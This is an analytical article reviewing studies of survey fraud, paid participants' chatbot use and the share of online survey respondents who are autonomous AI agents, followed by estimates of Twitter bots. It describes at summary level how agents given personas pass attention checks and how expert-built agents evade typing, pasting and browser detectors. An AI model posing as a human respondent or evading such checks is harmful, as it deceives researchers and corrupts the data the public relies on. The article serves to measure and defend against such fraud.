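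Estimates of the total are rough. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that CloudResearch vetted about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and judged that 65,000 of them (39%) gave unusable data. A market-research industry group also tested more than 4,000 respondents from four panels and discarded 30% to 40% of them. The industry group's figure includes people who were merely inattentive, so 40% is better read as the share of unusable data from unscreened sources, with fraud as an unknown part of it, although Moss treats the two results as agreeing on "forty percent fraud". Moss and his co-authors put the share of problematic respondents on vetted platforms, including their own company's, below 5%. Sulik, who does not sell access to such a platform, puts junk data at 5% to 10%, depending on the platform.

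### Bleach drinkers and Holocaust deniers

Bad answers distort survey results most when the survey asks about something rare. In May 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed 502 adults through an opt-in panel. Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, reported that 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to avoid Covid-19 infection, 4% soapy water and 4% household cleaner, though these groups could overlap. Four percent of US adults would be around ten million people.

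Litman and colleagues repeated the survey that summer with the same questions and supplier, first with 600 people and then with 688. Before any screening, they got the same 4% for each of the three. But they had also added trick questions, and in the first sample 5.8% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack and 12.2% said they could name from memory every senator who had ever served.

In the second sample, 55 people said they had drunk or gargled at least one of the cleaning products. Of these, 43 had failed a check for attention, English or yes-saying. The researchers asked the other 12 whether they had really meant it, and only three said yes. Two of those three said it had been an accident. The third reported being 20, having four children and weighing 1,900 pounds, and described the experience as "YXgyvuguhih".

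Litman and colleagues therefore conclude that problematic respondents accounted for 100% of the reports. That figure overstates what the checks did alone, because the team counted all 12 remaining claimants as problematic based on their follow-up answers. This guaranteed a rate of zero among everyone else. In the first sample, which had no follow-up questions, 1.3% of the people who passed its checks still reported drinking or gargling a cleaning product. The follow-up answers do justify the conclusion that bleach drinking was too rare for a survey like this to detect.

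One person who reported gargling soapy water explained that it was a childhood punishment for swearing, a very human misreading of the question. The respondent who typed gibberish could have been a bored person or a crude script, and the study's data could not show which.

In December 2023, an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". The result made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). In January 2024, Pew asked 5,140 adults on its own probability panel the same question in the same words. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults also said abortion should be illegal in all or most circumstances,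 compared with 23% in Pew's.

Pew inferred that many of YouGov's respondents were bogus from the size of the gap and from its own earlier experiments. It did not examine the respondents individually. In a February 2022 experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents who gave an age under 30 said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic and 2% of everyone else. The true share is close to zero in every group. Pew suspects that some bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions, though it isn't sure of the reason. If so, many of the "young adults" in such polls are not young and may not be American.

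The mixture formula used for AI tests gives a rough estimate of the share of bogus respondents, whether they were people or programs. If the true figure is 3% and every bogus respondent agreed with the statement, they made up about 18% of the poll's under-30s. If only half of them agreed, they made up about 36%.

### Reading a failed check

Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) warned in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that bots might already be taking part in behavioural experiments on Prolific, because one of their data sets contained unusual patterns of response times. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar task done offline, and found the concern unfounded. In a follow-up, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original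 team accepted that its markers could not establish that bots were present. It also showed videos of bots, built only by prompting an AI model, completing three standard kinds of experiment.

Passing a check isn't conclusive either. In an earlier Pew study, 76% of bogus respondents passed both an attention check and a check for answering too fast. Short or garbled answers to open-ended questions used to be one of the better signs of click-farm workers, but Moss reports in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud* that these workers can now produce fluent answers by pasting the question into a chatbot.

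The older studies can't show how many agents take surveys today, since Jaffe and colleagues collected their data between 2018 and 2023. But they do give a reason not to assume that every respondent who fails an AI test is an agent. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that about 40% of Mechanical Turk respondents failed its AI tests. CloudResearch had judged almost the same share of workers there, 39%, unusable before such agents existed. The match may be a coincidence, since the tests differed. But click-farm workers who read little English and fill in several surveys at once may fail AI tests far more often than the people tested in person for that paper.

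## How often do paid participants let a chatbot answer?

Published estimates range from 0% to 84%, and both extremes come from the same paper. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign of chatbot use among them. They suspected it in 41 of 49 people who took almost the same survey on Mechanical Turk. Most other estimates fall between 1% and 45%. They come from different platforms and tasks, and some are shares of people who have ever used a chatbot, while others are shares of the answers researchers received.

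### A task made for chatbots

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West posted a job on Mechanical Turk around 1 June 2023. It paid $1 for condensing the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words, a tedious task for a person that ChatGPT can do in a few seconds. Horta Ribeiro had used a version of the task in a study published in 2019, so the team already had summaries that people had certainly written. They trained a classifier to distinguish these from ChatGPT's summaries, then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers.

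The classifier rated 21 summaries (46%) as more likely AI than human, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be AI. The range of 33% to 46% reflects only the choice of cutoff. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together stretch from 20% to 61%.

The team also recorded what workers typed and pasted. Workers typed only five of the summaries entirely, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate, since one that wrongly flagged 40% of human summaries would still label all five correctly about 8% of the time. The pasted text is better evidence. Thirteen of the summaries with pasted text shared less than a tenth of the original abstract's wording, so their writers had not simply rearranged its sentences, and the classifier flagged ten of them as AI-written.

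A month later, a larger team including Andrew Gordon of Prolific ran the task on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates that chatbots produced about a third of 168 summaries submitted on 3 July 2023. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the rest. If that 9% were all false alarms, the estimate would fall to 29%.

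Three weeks later the team tried to bring the rate down. It split 720 new workers at random into nine groups of about 80. Some workers saw a direct request not to use AI, some a vaguer request to use their own words, and some neither. The researchers also showed some of them the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text, and blocked copying and pasting for others. They measured chatbot use with the classifier, by asking the workers, and with a strict rule that counted only people who had finished impossibly fast or had pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page. The table shows five of the nine groups.

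| Group | Classifier | Workers' own account | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Copying and pasting blocked | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct request, abstract shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Direct request, copying and pasting blocked | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

The top row shows three estimates of chatbot use for the same people, and the highest is two and a half times the lowest. The strict rule and the workers' self-reports also identified mostly different workers. Across all nine groups, the strict rule caught 31 workers, of whom 11 admitted using a chatbot. It missed another 31 who admitted using one.

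Some of the drops in the table are artefacts. Blocking paste took the strict rule's count from 10.9% to 1.2%, but half of what that rule counts is traces of pasting, which nobody can leave when pasting is impossible. The direct request cut admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, perhaps partly because people dislike admitting to something a researcher has just asked them not to do. The classifier is less affected by these problems. By its count, a direct request combined with one of the obstacles cut chatbot use by about 40%, and either one alone did much less. The request also had a drawback, since among the summaries the classifier judged human, those from workers directly asked not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

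### Admissions and paste counts

Zhang, Janet Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific participants, and 34% reported having used AI in past surveys. This is also about a third, but of participants rather than answers. According to an account from Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a quarter sometimes used it for help with writing, and fewer than a tenth used it very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Many of those who never used it gave moral reasons, for example that it would be cheating. The researchers had promised participants that admitting AI use would not exclude them from later studies.

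Someone who used a chatbot in one survey out of a hundred adds as much to that 34% as someone who uses one every time, so the figure is compatible with almost any share of AI-assisted answers.

The highest figure for a single Prolific study is 45%, from a pilot by Rilla and colleagues. In a draft dated November 2025, the team reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions. The version that appeared in June 2026, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* by Rilla, Werner and colleagues, is more careful. It reports that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste, "suggesting potential cases" of AI use. In the main study, the team blocked copying and pasting but still recorded attempts, and only 4.7% of participants tried. The 2025 draft presents these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

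### One survey on two platforms

Xu and Malkin wanted a task closer to an ordinary survey than summarising, so they wrote a survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and open questions. They paid $1.25 for about five minutes. Every participant lived in the United States and had an approval rate above 98%.

On Prolific, the researchers' copy-and-paste rules flagged 4 of the 50 people who took the basic version, 1 of the 50 who took a version twice as long, and none of the 50 who were asked to promise not to use AI. With groups this small, none of these differences is statistically significant. Four out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

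On Mechanical Turk the gap was far too large to be chance. The paste rules and participants' own admissions together identified 41 of 49 people (84%) as suspected chatbot users. Twenty of the 49 had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did, which suggests that some of them were working together. Across both platforms, only 67% of suspected chatbot users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 91% of other participants, although all three leading chatbots answered it correctly in the researchers' tests. The suspected users probably used a chatbot for the text boxes and clicked through the rest without reading. Their behavior resembles that of the click-farm workers Aaron Moss has described, who now paste open questions into a chatbot, and is a poor guide to what an ordinary American participant does.

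Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk did not make the data reliable. Of the 51 people who took that version, 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Another 14% sent no keystroke records, so they may have disabled the script that recorded typing and blocked pasting. The researchers judged that at least 27.5% of the 51 had still used a chatbot.

Other researchers have found a similar gap between platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used a test that checks for unnaturally fast or even typing, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting. The test flagged 1.5% of respondents on Prolific and 37% on Mechanical Turk. Amazon gives 30 September 2026 as the date Mechanical Turk closes permanently, so the 84% describes a site that researchers can no longer use.

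Two further estimates from 2025 and early 2026 are also in single digits. In one, the keystroke tool described in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged about 9% of 928 people in three Prolific studies run between May and July 2025, even though the studies had measures to deter cheating. The flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. The researchers can't rule out human stand-ins and describe the 9% as AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding".

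In a letter to the journal PNAS in early 2026, Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick published a lower rate, which Sehgal and colleagues give as 4.4%. Westwood and Frederick audited one platform and flagged people by typing speed and pasting. Rothschild and colleagues object that nothing in the letter indicates that Westwood and Frederick first applied the established methods for preventing and detecting chatbot help, so the rate is probably higher than a typical researcher would see after routine quality controls. They also complain that the letter omits the questionnaire, the sampling protocol and the analysis.

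The complaint about missing details is the more serious one, because without the questionnaire nobody can tell whether the 4.4% came from a survey with many essay questions or one with a single text box. Removing suspect answers afterwards changes which answers a researcher keeps, but not how often participants use chatbots, so 4.4% could still be right as a measure of behaviour. The prevention methods that Rothschild and colleagues cite, listed in the table above, left more than half of the chatbot use in place.

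### What the chat histories show

Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records and estimated that ChatGPT contributed to 1.00% of submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). Unlike the earlier figures, this estimate does not rely on traces, such as a paste or a turn of phrase, or on what people are willing to admit. The records cover more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, so the estimate does not depend on one researcher's choice of task. It includes help that a study allowed, because the team usually could not see a study's rules.

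Most of the help was brief, and workers seem to have used ChatGPT for particular questions and done the rest themselves. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker sent ChatGPT one message and got one reply. In the others, the time between the first and last message was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for an attitude, a preference or something else personal to the respondent, which many surveys exist to collect.

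The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the sample, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. The published percentages imply that even these 21 used ChatGPT on only about one submission in eighteen.

This concentration makes the estimate sensitive to who agreed to take part, because a worker who uses a chatbot constantly has reason not to share records. The researchers reduced that risk by asking for the Prolific records months after the chat histories, in an invitation that did not mention the histories. The workers who declined had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. Even if refusals had hidden another 21 people like the heaviest users, the rate would rise to only about 1.5%.

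Sehgal and colleagues detected no rise in the rate over the three years. But they counted each worker's submissions only from that worker's first recorded ChatGPT message, so the finding applies to people who were already using ChatGPT. Because many more people started using ChatGPT in those years, the rate across all of Prolific could have risen even if the rate among users stayed flat.

### People who ever did it, and submissions

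Of the same 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. This is compatible with workers using it on only 1% of submissions, because they had made about 1,750 submissions each on average. A worker who used it on an average of one in 1,000 submissions would have an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750. Only 13.5% of the workers had used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

The 68% is harder to reconcile with workers' own reports. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 and estimated the share who had ever used AI on a study at 11.3% from a direct question and 14.2% from a list experiment. A follow-up survey found that about 63% of those workers use ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of the weekly users had used it on a study, at least 43% of all the workers would have done so, three times the higher estimate.

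Several things could explain the gap. The workers who donated histories were experienced and had many chances to use AI. The survey asked whether people had used AI "to help complete" a study, and someone who once looked up a word may not count that, or may not remember it. A list experiment lets people admit AI use privately but can't correct for forgetting. Errors by the language model that labelled the chats matter much more for the 68% than for the 1%. Workers who had messaged ChatGPT during any study had done so in 39 studies on average, and one wrong label was enough to count a worker as a user. The share of people who have ever used AI to help with a study is therefore uncertain, somewhere between about one in nine and two in three, but the share of submissions is much better established.

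The study's main limits are that it covers only one platform, one chatbot and people who use that chatbot every week. If Prolific workers who don't use ChatGPT weekly never got AI help, the rate for the whole platform would be about 0.6%. If donors got as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT, their rate would be about 2%. It would reach the 9% found with the keystroke tool only if they got eight times as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT. The effect of studying only one platform is harder to estimate, but the Mechanical Turk results show that the 1% rate might be far off for a site with weaker checks on its workers.

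The kind of task explains most of the remaining difference. In July 2023, which the chat histories cover, about a third of Prolific workers used a chatbot to summarise a medical abstract. The 1% is an average over all kinds of studies, including short questionnaires that require no writing, and it also counts submissions that workers abandoned or were turned away from. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* also ranks tasks with a lot of writing as the most exposed.

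About 57% of the assisted submissions involved free-form answers, or roughly 0.6% of all submissions. If one Prolific submission in ten asks for written answers, which is a guess, the rate among those would be about 6%. That is close to the 4% to 9% that researchers have found by recording typing and pasting. This rough calculation shows that a survey with several open questions can have a much higher rate than the platform as a whole.

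Workers risk little by using a chatbot. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the worker's own chat contained the study's instruction not to use AI, and researchers paid for all 60. They may not have noticed, since the available tools detect only some AI use. According to Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks*, the company's check for AI help works only on free-text questions, so it misses help with choices and ratings.

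## How many survey respondents are autonomous AI agents?

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in PNAS that November, reports the experiment behind much of the current worry about AI survey respondents. Westwood built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it a made-up person to play in each run, with an age, race, education, income and home state drawn at random using census figures. He used one prompt of about 500 words for every kind of question. The agent answered 20 attention checks from published papers 300 times each and got 10 of the 6,000 answers wrong, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also passed nearly all the trick questions that researchers use to detect bots.

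The pass rate measures only the answers. To save time, Westwood took them straight from the model instead of having the agent enter them in a live survey, though he documents one full run. The 6,000 trials therefore can't show whether checks of typing, mouse movement or browser software would have caught the agent. Westwood adds that the agent could enter data on survey pages protected by Google's reCAPTCHA, but this is weak evidence that it would escape detection, because reCAPTCHA can score visitors without stopping them. In Gordon's test at Prolific, the agents also finished the survey, but their average reCAPTCHA score was 0.69, against 0.98 for people.

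Westwood did not run the agent on a real panel, and he writes that he does "not contend that synthetic respondents dominate online survey panels". He cites two figures as signs that AI fraud is happening, but neither measures how many respondents are agents. One is a data-quality firm's estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, whether or not AI was involved. The other is a finding that about a third of Prolific participants had used AI on open-ended questions.

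### Two attempts at a count

Two teams have since looked for agents on the platforms themselves. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his colleagues did the larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They preregistered it and recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms, including first-party panels, marketplaces and hybrids of the two. Prolific's browser check flagged between 11% and 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else.

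The check was piloted on 124 people, too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 2.4%, so it could flag 1% of respondents even if none were agents.

The main study sets a much tighter limit. According to Retraction Watch, the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from outside Mechanical Turk. There can't be more false alarms than flags, so the check's false-positive rate among ordinary paid respondents is probably no higher than about 1%. Even after correcting for false alarms at that rate, about 10% to 15% of Mechanical Turk responses still look automated. The correction would be too small if the check wrongly flags the computers that some Mechanical Turk workers used, such as server farms that hid the workers' location.

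The check could also miss agents. Even if it missed 45% of them, the upper limit from its pilot, a flagged share of 1% would mean that just under 2% of responses came from agents.

Grace Zhang, Oleg Urminsky, Craig Fox and colleagues ran the second study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus). They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the people failed and more than 40% of the agent runs failed, and counted any respondent who failed at least one as possible AI. This rule flagged 2.4% of the people and every run of the three agents when given simple instructions. The 2.4% slightly understates how often the tests would flag other people, because the team chose the five tests partly by how those same 211 people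 did.

The table gives the results for 893 respondents on seven platforms. For the last column, I apply the correction formula with a false-positive rate of 2.4% and assume that the five tests miss no agents.

| Source | Respondents | Failed typing test | Failed any of five tests | Estimated agent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
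| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The estimates run from about 4% to 40%, but the samples are small. Prolific's 6.0% is 12 of 200 respondents, and the difference from the in-person group is not statistically significant. Allowing for chance in both groups, the share of agents on Prolific could be from zero to about 8%. The differences between Prolific, Verasight, Connect and Cint Theorem could also be due to chance. Mechanical Turk's rate is significantly higher than every other platform's.

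If the tests miss some agents, the true shares are higher. Excluding one agent built with full knowledge of the tests, the lowest detection rate in the study was 66.7%, for Atlas with a person helping it. If the tests caught only 66.7% of agents on the platforms, the estimates would be 5.6% for Prolific and 60% for Mechanical Turk.

A week after the study appeared, PNAS published a commentary that treats the raw failure rates as rates of AI. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write that the results confirmed "significant penetration of AI bots" on all the major platforms, from 6% to 41%. The data do not support that for Prolific, where the failure rate was not significantly higher than among people tested in person. Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude that some platforms currently seem to have few agents.

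### Why the counts differ

The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of about three on Mechanical Turk and by more on most other platforms. The typing test, which looks for unnatural typing and pasting, explains much of the gap. No one tested in person failed it. Every run of every agent that worked without human help failed it, except for the agent whose designer knew the tests. So a respondent who passed the typing test but failed another one typed in a way that almost none of the tested agents did.

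Nine of the 12 people flagged on Prolific fit that description. Seven of them failed by picking an answer that hidden text instructed software to pick. A person clicking at random will sometimes pick that answer too, and Prolific's paid respondents may click at random more often than people sitting with a research assistant.

The typing column is therefore probably a better guide than the total, at least for agents like the ones tested. On Prolific it is 1.5%, or three respondents, which is close to Gordon's 1% or less. All three could be human, since no failures among 211 people is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.4%.

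Some failures on the typing test must also come from people. Zhang and colleagues note that online participants may look up answers or paste text, which the people they tested in person had little chance to do. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer may fail the typing test, but Prolific's browser check isn't designed to catch them. The difference matters most on Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin suspected 84% of one group of using a chatbot. Both results there could be right if automated browsers produced 11% to 16% of responses and people who pasted text accounted for most of the other failures.

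The survey's last question asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who had failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who had passed. This difference doesn't show whether the respondents who failed were AI agents, because people who had just pasted in an answer from ChatGPT might also approve of using AI.

The gap is harder to explain on Cint Theorem, Clickworker and Qualtrics, where 8% to 12% of respondents failed the typing test. Using Prolific's check, Gordon and colleagues flagged 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk. If agents caused all the typing failures, and both studies included platforms like these, the check must have missed roughly nine in ten agents. That is unlikely, although the check's pilot left out some agents, such as Manus.

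The order of the platforms also suggests that people caused many of the failures. Tchernichovski and Jacoby note that the differences between platforms follow "long-standing differences in data quality", which are older than agents that can take surveys. Gordon and colleagues found that first-party panels gave better data than hybrid platforms, which gave better data than marketplaces. These differences were several times larger than any effect of agents or chatbot help. The argument isn't decisive, because agents would also be most common where a platform checks its members least.

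The studies may also have recruited different kinds of people. Retraction Watch reports that Gordon's study used participants with high approval ratings. If the main survey did this as well as the pilot, it would have excluded many accounts that researchers had already caught cheating.

I think agents gave fewer than 2% of the answers on Prolific when these studies ran. On the other platforms that are still open, the evidence is consistent with anything from almost none to about 10%, and I think the lower half of that range is more likely.

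These figures cover only AI agents, and a platform with few agents can still have many fraudulent respondents. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* analysed the IP addresses of 4,225 responses collected on Prolific. Five signs of possible fraud rose quickly in data from autumn 2024 and winter 2025, when up to about 40% of responses looked suspicious. Five standard quality checks missed the problem. The 40% is not an estimate of AI use, because an IP address can suggest that someone is hiding their location but can't show whether a person or a program gave the answers.

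In a second analysis, of 4,624 responses, the same researchers found significantly worse data integrity on Prolific than on Connect or Qualtrics's panels between winter 2024 and spring 2025. Zhang and colleagues later found the lowest failure rate on Prolific and one of the highest on Qualtrics. Either the platforms' relative data quality changed within about a year, or the two methods detect different kinds of cheating. Either way, a platform's good result on one test doesn't reliably predict its data quality in the next study.

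### The argument over Westwood's paper

Some of the researchers who disagree about the number of agents have a financial stake. Prolific funded Gordon's study and employs two of its authors, and a third used to advise the company, according to Retraction Watch. The other authors said the company had not paid them. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects to this financial stake and to the closed detector.

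Prolific has a financial stake in this question. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, uses the same study to promote first-party panels like Prolific's. It puts the cost of a respondent who meets a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on such panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Bradley also promises customers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected. This promise gives Prolific a good reason to keep agents out, but it also means Prolific loses money on every agent it reports.

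The best reply to Westwood is that Zhang's team, which used its own tests and has published its data and materials, also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific. His objection is stronger for the marketplaces, where the figure of 1% or less depends on the closed detector and no outside team has reproduced it.

Rothschild and colleagues make a similar complaint about Westwood, writing that nobody can independently validate his central claims because he withholds his code. This is only partly right. Westwood has published the code that generates and analyses the answers, which is enough to check the 99.8%. He held back the scripts that enter answers into a live survey, because others could misuse them, and invites researchers to contact him about access. Outsiders therefore can't easily check his claim that the agent can get through a real survey unnoticed. Gordon, who signed the complaint,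 also relies in his own study on a detector that outsiders can't examine.

Their second complaint, about missing benchmarks, has some merit. Westwood acknowledges that he did not compare his agent's answers with those of a large human sample. His agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, while people in Prolific's pilot passed only 86%. A human comparison would therefore have strengthened his main point by showing that attention checks remove more people than agents. It might also have revealed ways to tell the two apart. For example, his agent named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which he calls unrealistically high for a typical person.

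Neither side tested Westwood's agent against the newer detectors. Prolific built its own agent to test them, which Gordon describes as closer to Westwood's than the commercial agents are. But it was the only agent in the pilot that often failed ordinary attention checks, so it was worse at taking surveys. This may not matter much, because Prolific's check examines the software rather than the answers.

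Zhang and colleagues expanded Westwood's prompt with advice on avoiding the kinds of test they used, and gave it to the three commercial agents. The typing test alone caught every run in which the agent worked by itself. It also caught every run of six agents that independent experts had designed to escape detection without seeing the survey. A seventh expert knew all the tests and could practise on the survey while building an agent, and the tests never caught the finished version. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run to earn $1. Westwood had estimated that his agent cost about $0.05 per survey.

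The team thinks it unlikely that many such agents went unnoticed, because running them would lose money. That argument works for people who cheat to earn a dollar, but it is weaker for anyone willing to pay $6 an answer to influence a poll. The cost of running agents has also been falling fast.

The dispute is also about whether an agent that can complete a survey could join a panel and stay in it. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, told the Association for Psychological Science that giving your own agent your own survey is like taking money from a piggy bank, while getting an agent into a survey on a managed platform is like robbing a bank vault. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, goes further and asks whether the risk "even truly exists". Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for this argument. They examined how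 the platforms with low failure rates enrol people and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. However, enrolment checks do little to stop a genuine member from later handing the work to an agent.

Litman also said that CloudResearch can identify agents with "pretty much 100% accuracy". Yet 10.8% of respondents on Connect, his company's platform, failed at least one of Zhang's tests. If his claim is right and the company was using that technology on Connect, nearly all of those respondents were people. Otherwise, some may have been agents that the company missed. Nobody has published a comparison of CloudResearch's flags with Zhang's, which would show which explanation is right.

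### A false alarm about experiments

PNAS also published a warning from Van der Stigchel and colleagues that bots might already be taking part in experiments on Prolific. In their experiment there, 39 participants took a standard attention test, responding as fast as they could when a target appeared. Human response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, vary more when the average is slower, and depend slightly on the previous response. The researchers simulated the times a crude program might produce by drawing each one independently from a bell curve. Several participants' response times resembled the simulation more than the usual human pattern.

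The comparison included no real bots. For each person, the researchers measured how variation rises with the average across only six conditions, and a correlation calculated from six points can easily come out near zero by chance. With 39 people and three signs to check, some will also look odd on one of them. The suspicious signs did not all appear in the same people. The team took this as evidence that bots vary in sophistication, but chance would produce the same pattern.

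The team later accepted Chetverikov's criticism of these signs, which removed the evidence that bots had taken part in the Prolific study. But the team's videos of bots doing experiments, described in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, strengthened the evidence that bots could take part. The videos also undercut Chetverikov's argument, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, that nobody could profitably build a bot for one particular task. The team had made its bots by prompting alone, so a cheat might not need to build anything for each task.

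### Open links and newer agents

These rates don't apply to surveys that anyone with the link can take. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that a podiatry team launched in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. It received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of them. If only the expected 60 were genuine, 97% were fake. The jump suggests automation, but scripted bots caused similar floods before AI agents existed. The share of automated responses in an open survey depends mostly on whether someone with a program finds the link, so an average across such surveys would be little help in predicting the share in a new one.

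The platform counts are also getting old. Zhang's paper appeared in October 2026, but an earlier preprint of *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives the same range of 6% to 41%, using data from before the spring. Gordon's study was also out by May. He told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

In July 2026, *The Bot Olympics* (Reuben Paris, 2026) gave an update on CloudResearch's planned contest between AI agents and detection tools. The contest now has a $50,000 prize pool, and its organisers want to hold a new round every few months and publish the results. They say that if nobody can claim the prize, bots can be detected and the panic was overblown. But people whose agents earn money unnoticed have little reason to hand them to the companies trying to catch them. Even if the detectors caught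 every agent in the contest, someone would still have to run them on each platform's ordinary respondents to measure how many are agents.

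## How much of social media and the web is automated or written by AI?

Survey companies pay their members, so they keep some record of who those members are. Most social media accounts are free, and only the company can see the technical records, such as phone numbers and internet addresses, that help separate people from programs. Outsiders have had to judge whether accounts are automated from their public behaviour, or run AI detectors on what they post. The two methods measure different things, because an automated account may only repost what people wrote, and some text written by ChatGPT is posted by people.

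### Counting bots on Twitter

The most quoted estimate is that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots, meaning accounts that software controls. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) made this estimate in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* by training a program on about 15,000 bots that an earlier team had lured with decoy accounts, and on 16,000 accounts run by people. The program used 1,150 features, including follower counts, posting times and word use, to score each account from 0 to 1. Because the decoys had caught fairly simple bots years before, the team also labelled 3,000 profiles by hand with the help of four volunteers. The program then scored 14 million English-language accounts.

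The program put the share of bots at 9% when the team trained it only on the decoy data, and at up to 15% when they trained it only on the hand-labelled accounts. The range comes from two ideas of what a bot looks like, not a margin of error. On average, any two labellers agreed on 75% of accounts. The team left out accounts that had posted fewer than 90 times in three months, so the estimate doesn't cover casual users.

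Twitter's own figures were lower. In 2014 it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that between 5% and 8.5% of its users were bots. In later disclosures, according to *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), it put false or spam accounts below 5% of "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that log in on a given day through Twitter's website or an app that can show adverts. This measure might not include bots that post only through Twitter's programming interface.

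Twitter's 5% figure became part of a legal dispute in 2022. Elon Musk agreed in April to buy the company and tried to withdraw in July, partly on the ground that Twitter had understated its fake accounts. He objected that its reviewers looked at only about 100 accounts a day. That is about 9,000 a quarter, which is enough to estimate a 5% share to within half a percentage point. It was less clear whether the reviewers could recognise a fake account, and outsiders couldn't check because Twitter kept the sample private. Musk's lawyers used Botometer, a public scoring tool that grew out of Varol's program. Twitter replied in court papers that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's own account as probably a bot. Musk completed the purchase in October, and the court never ruled on the number.

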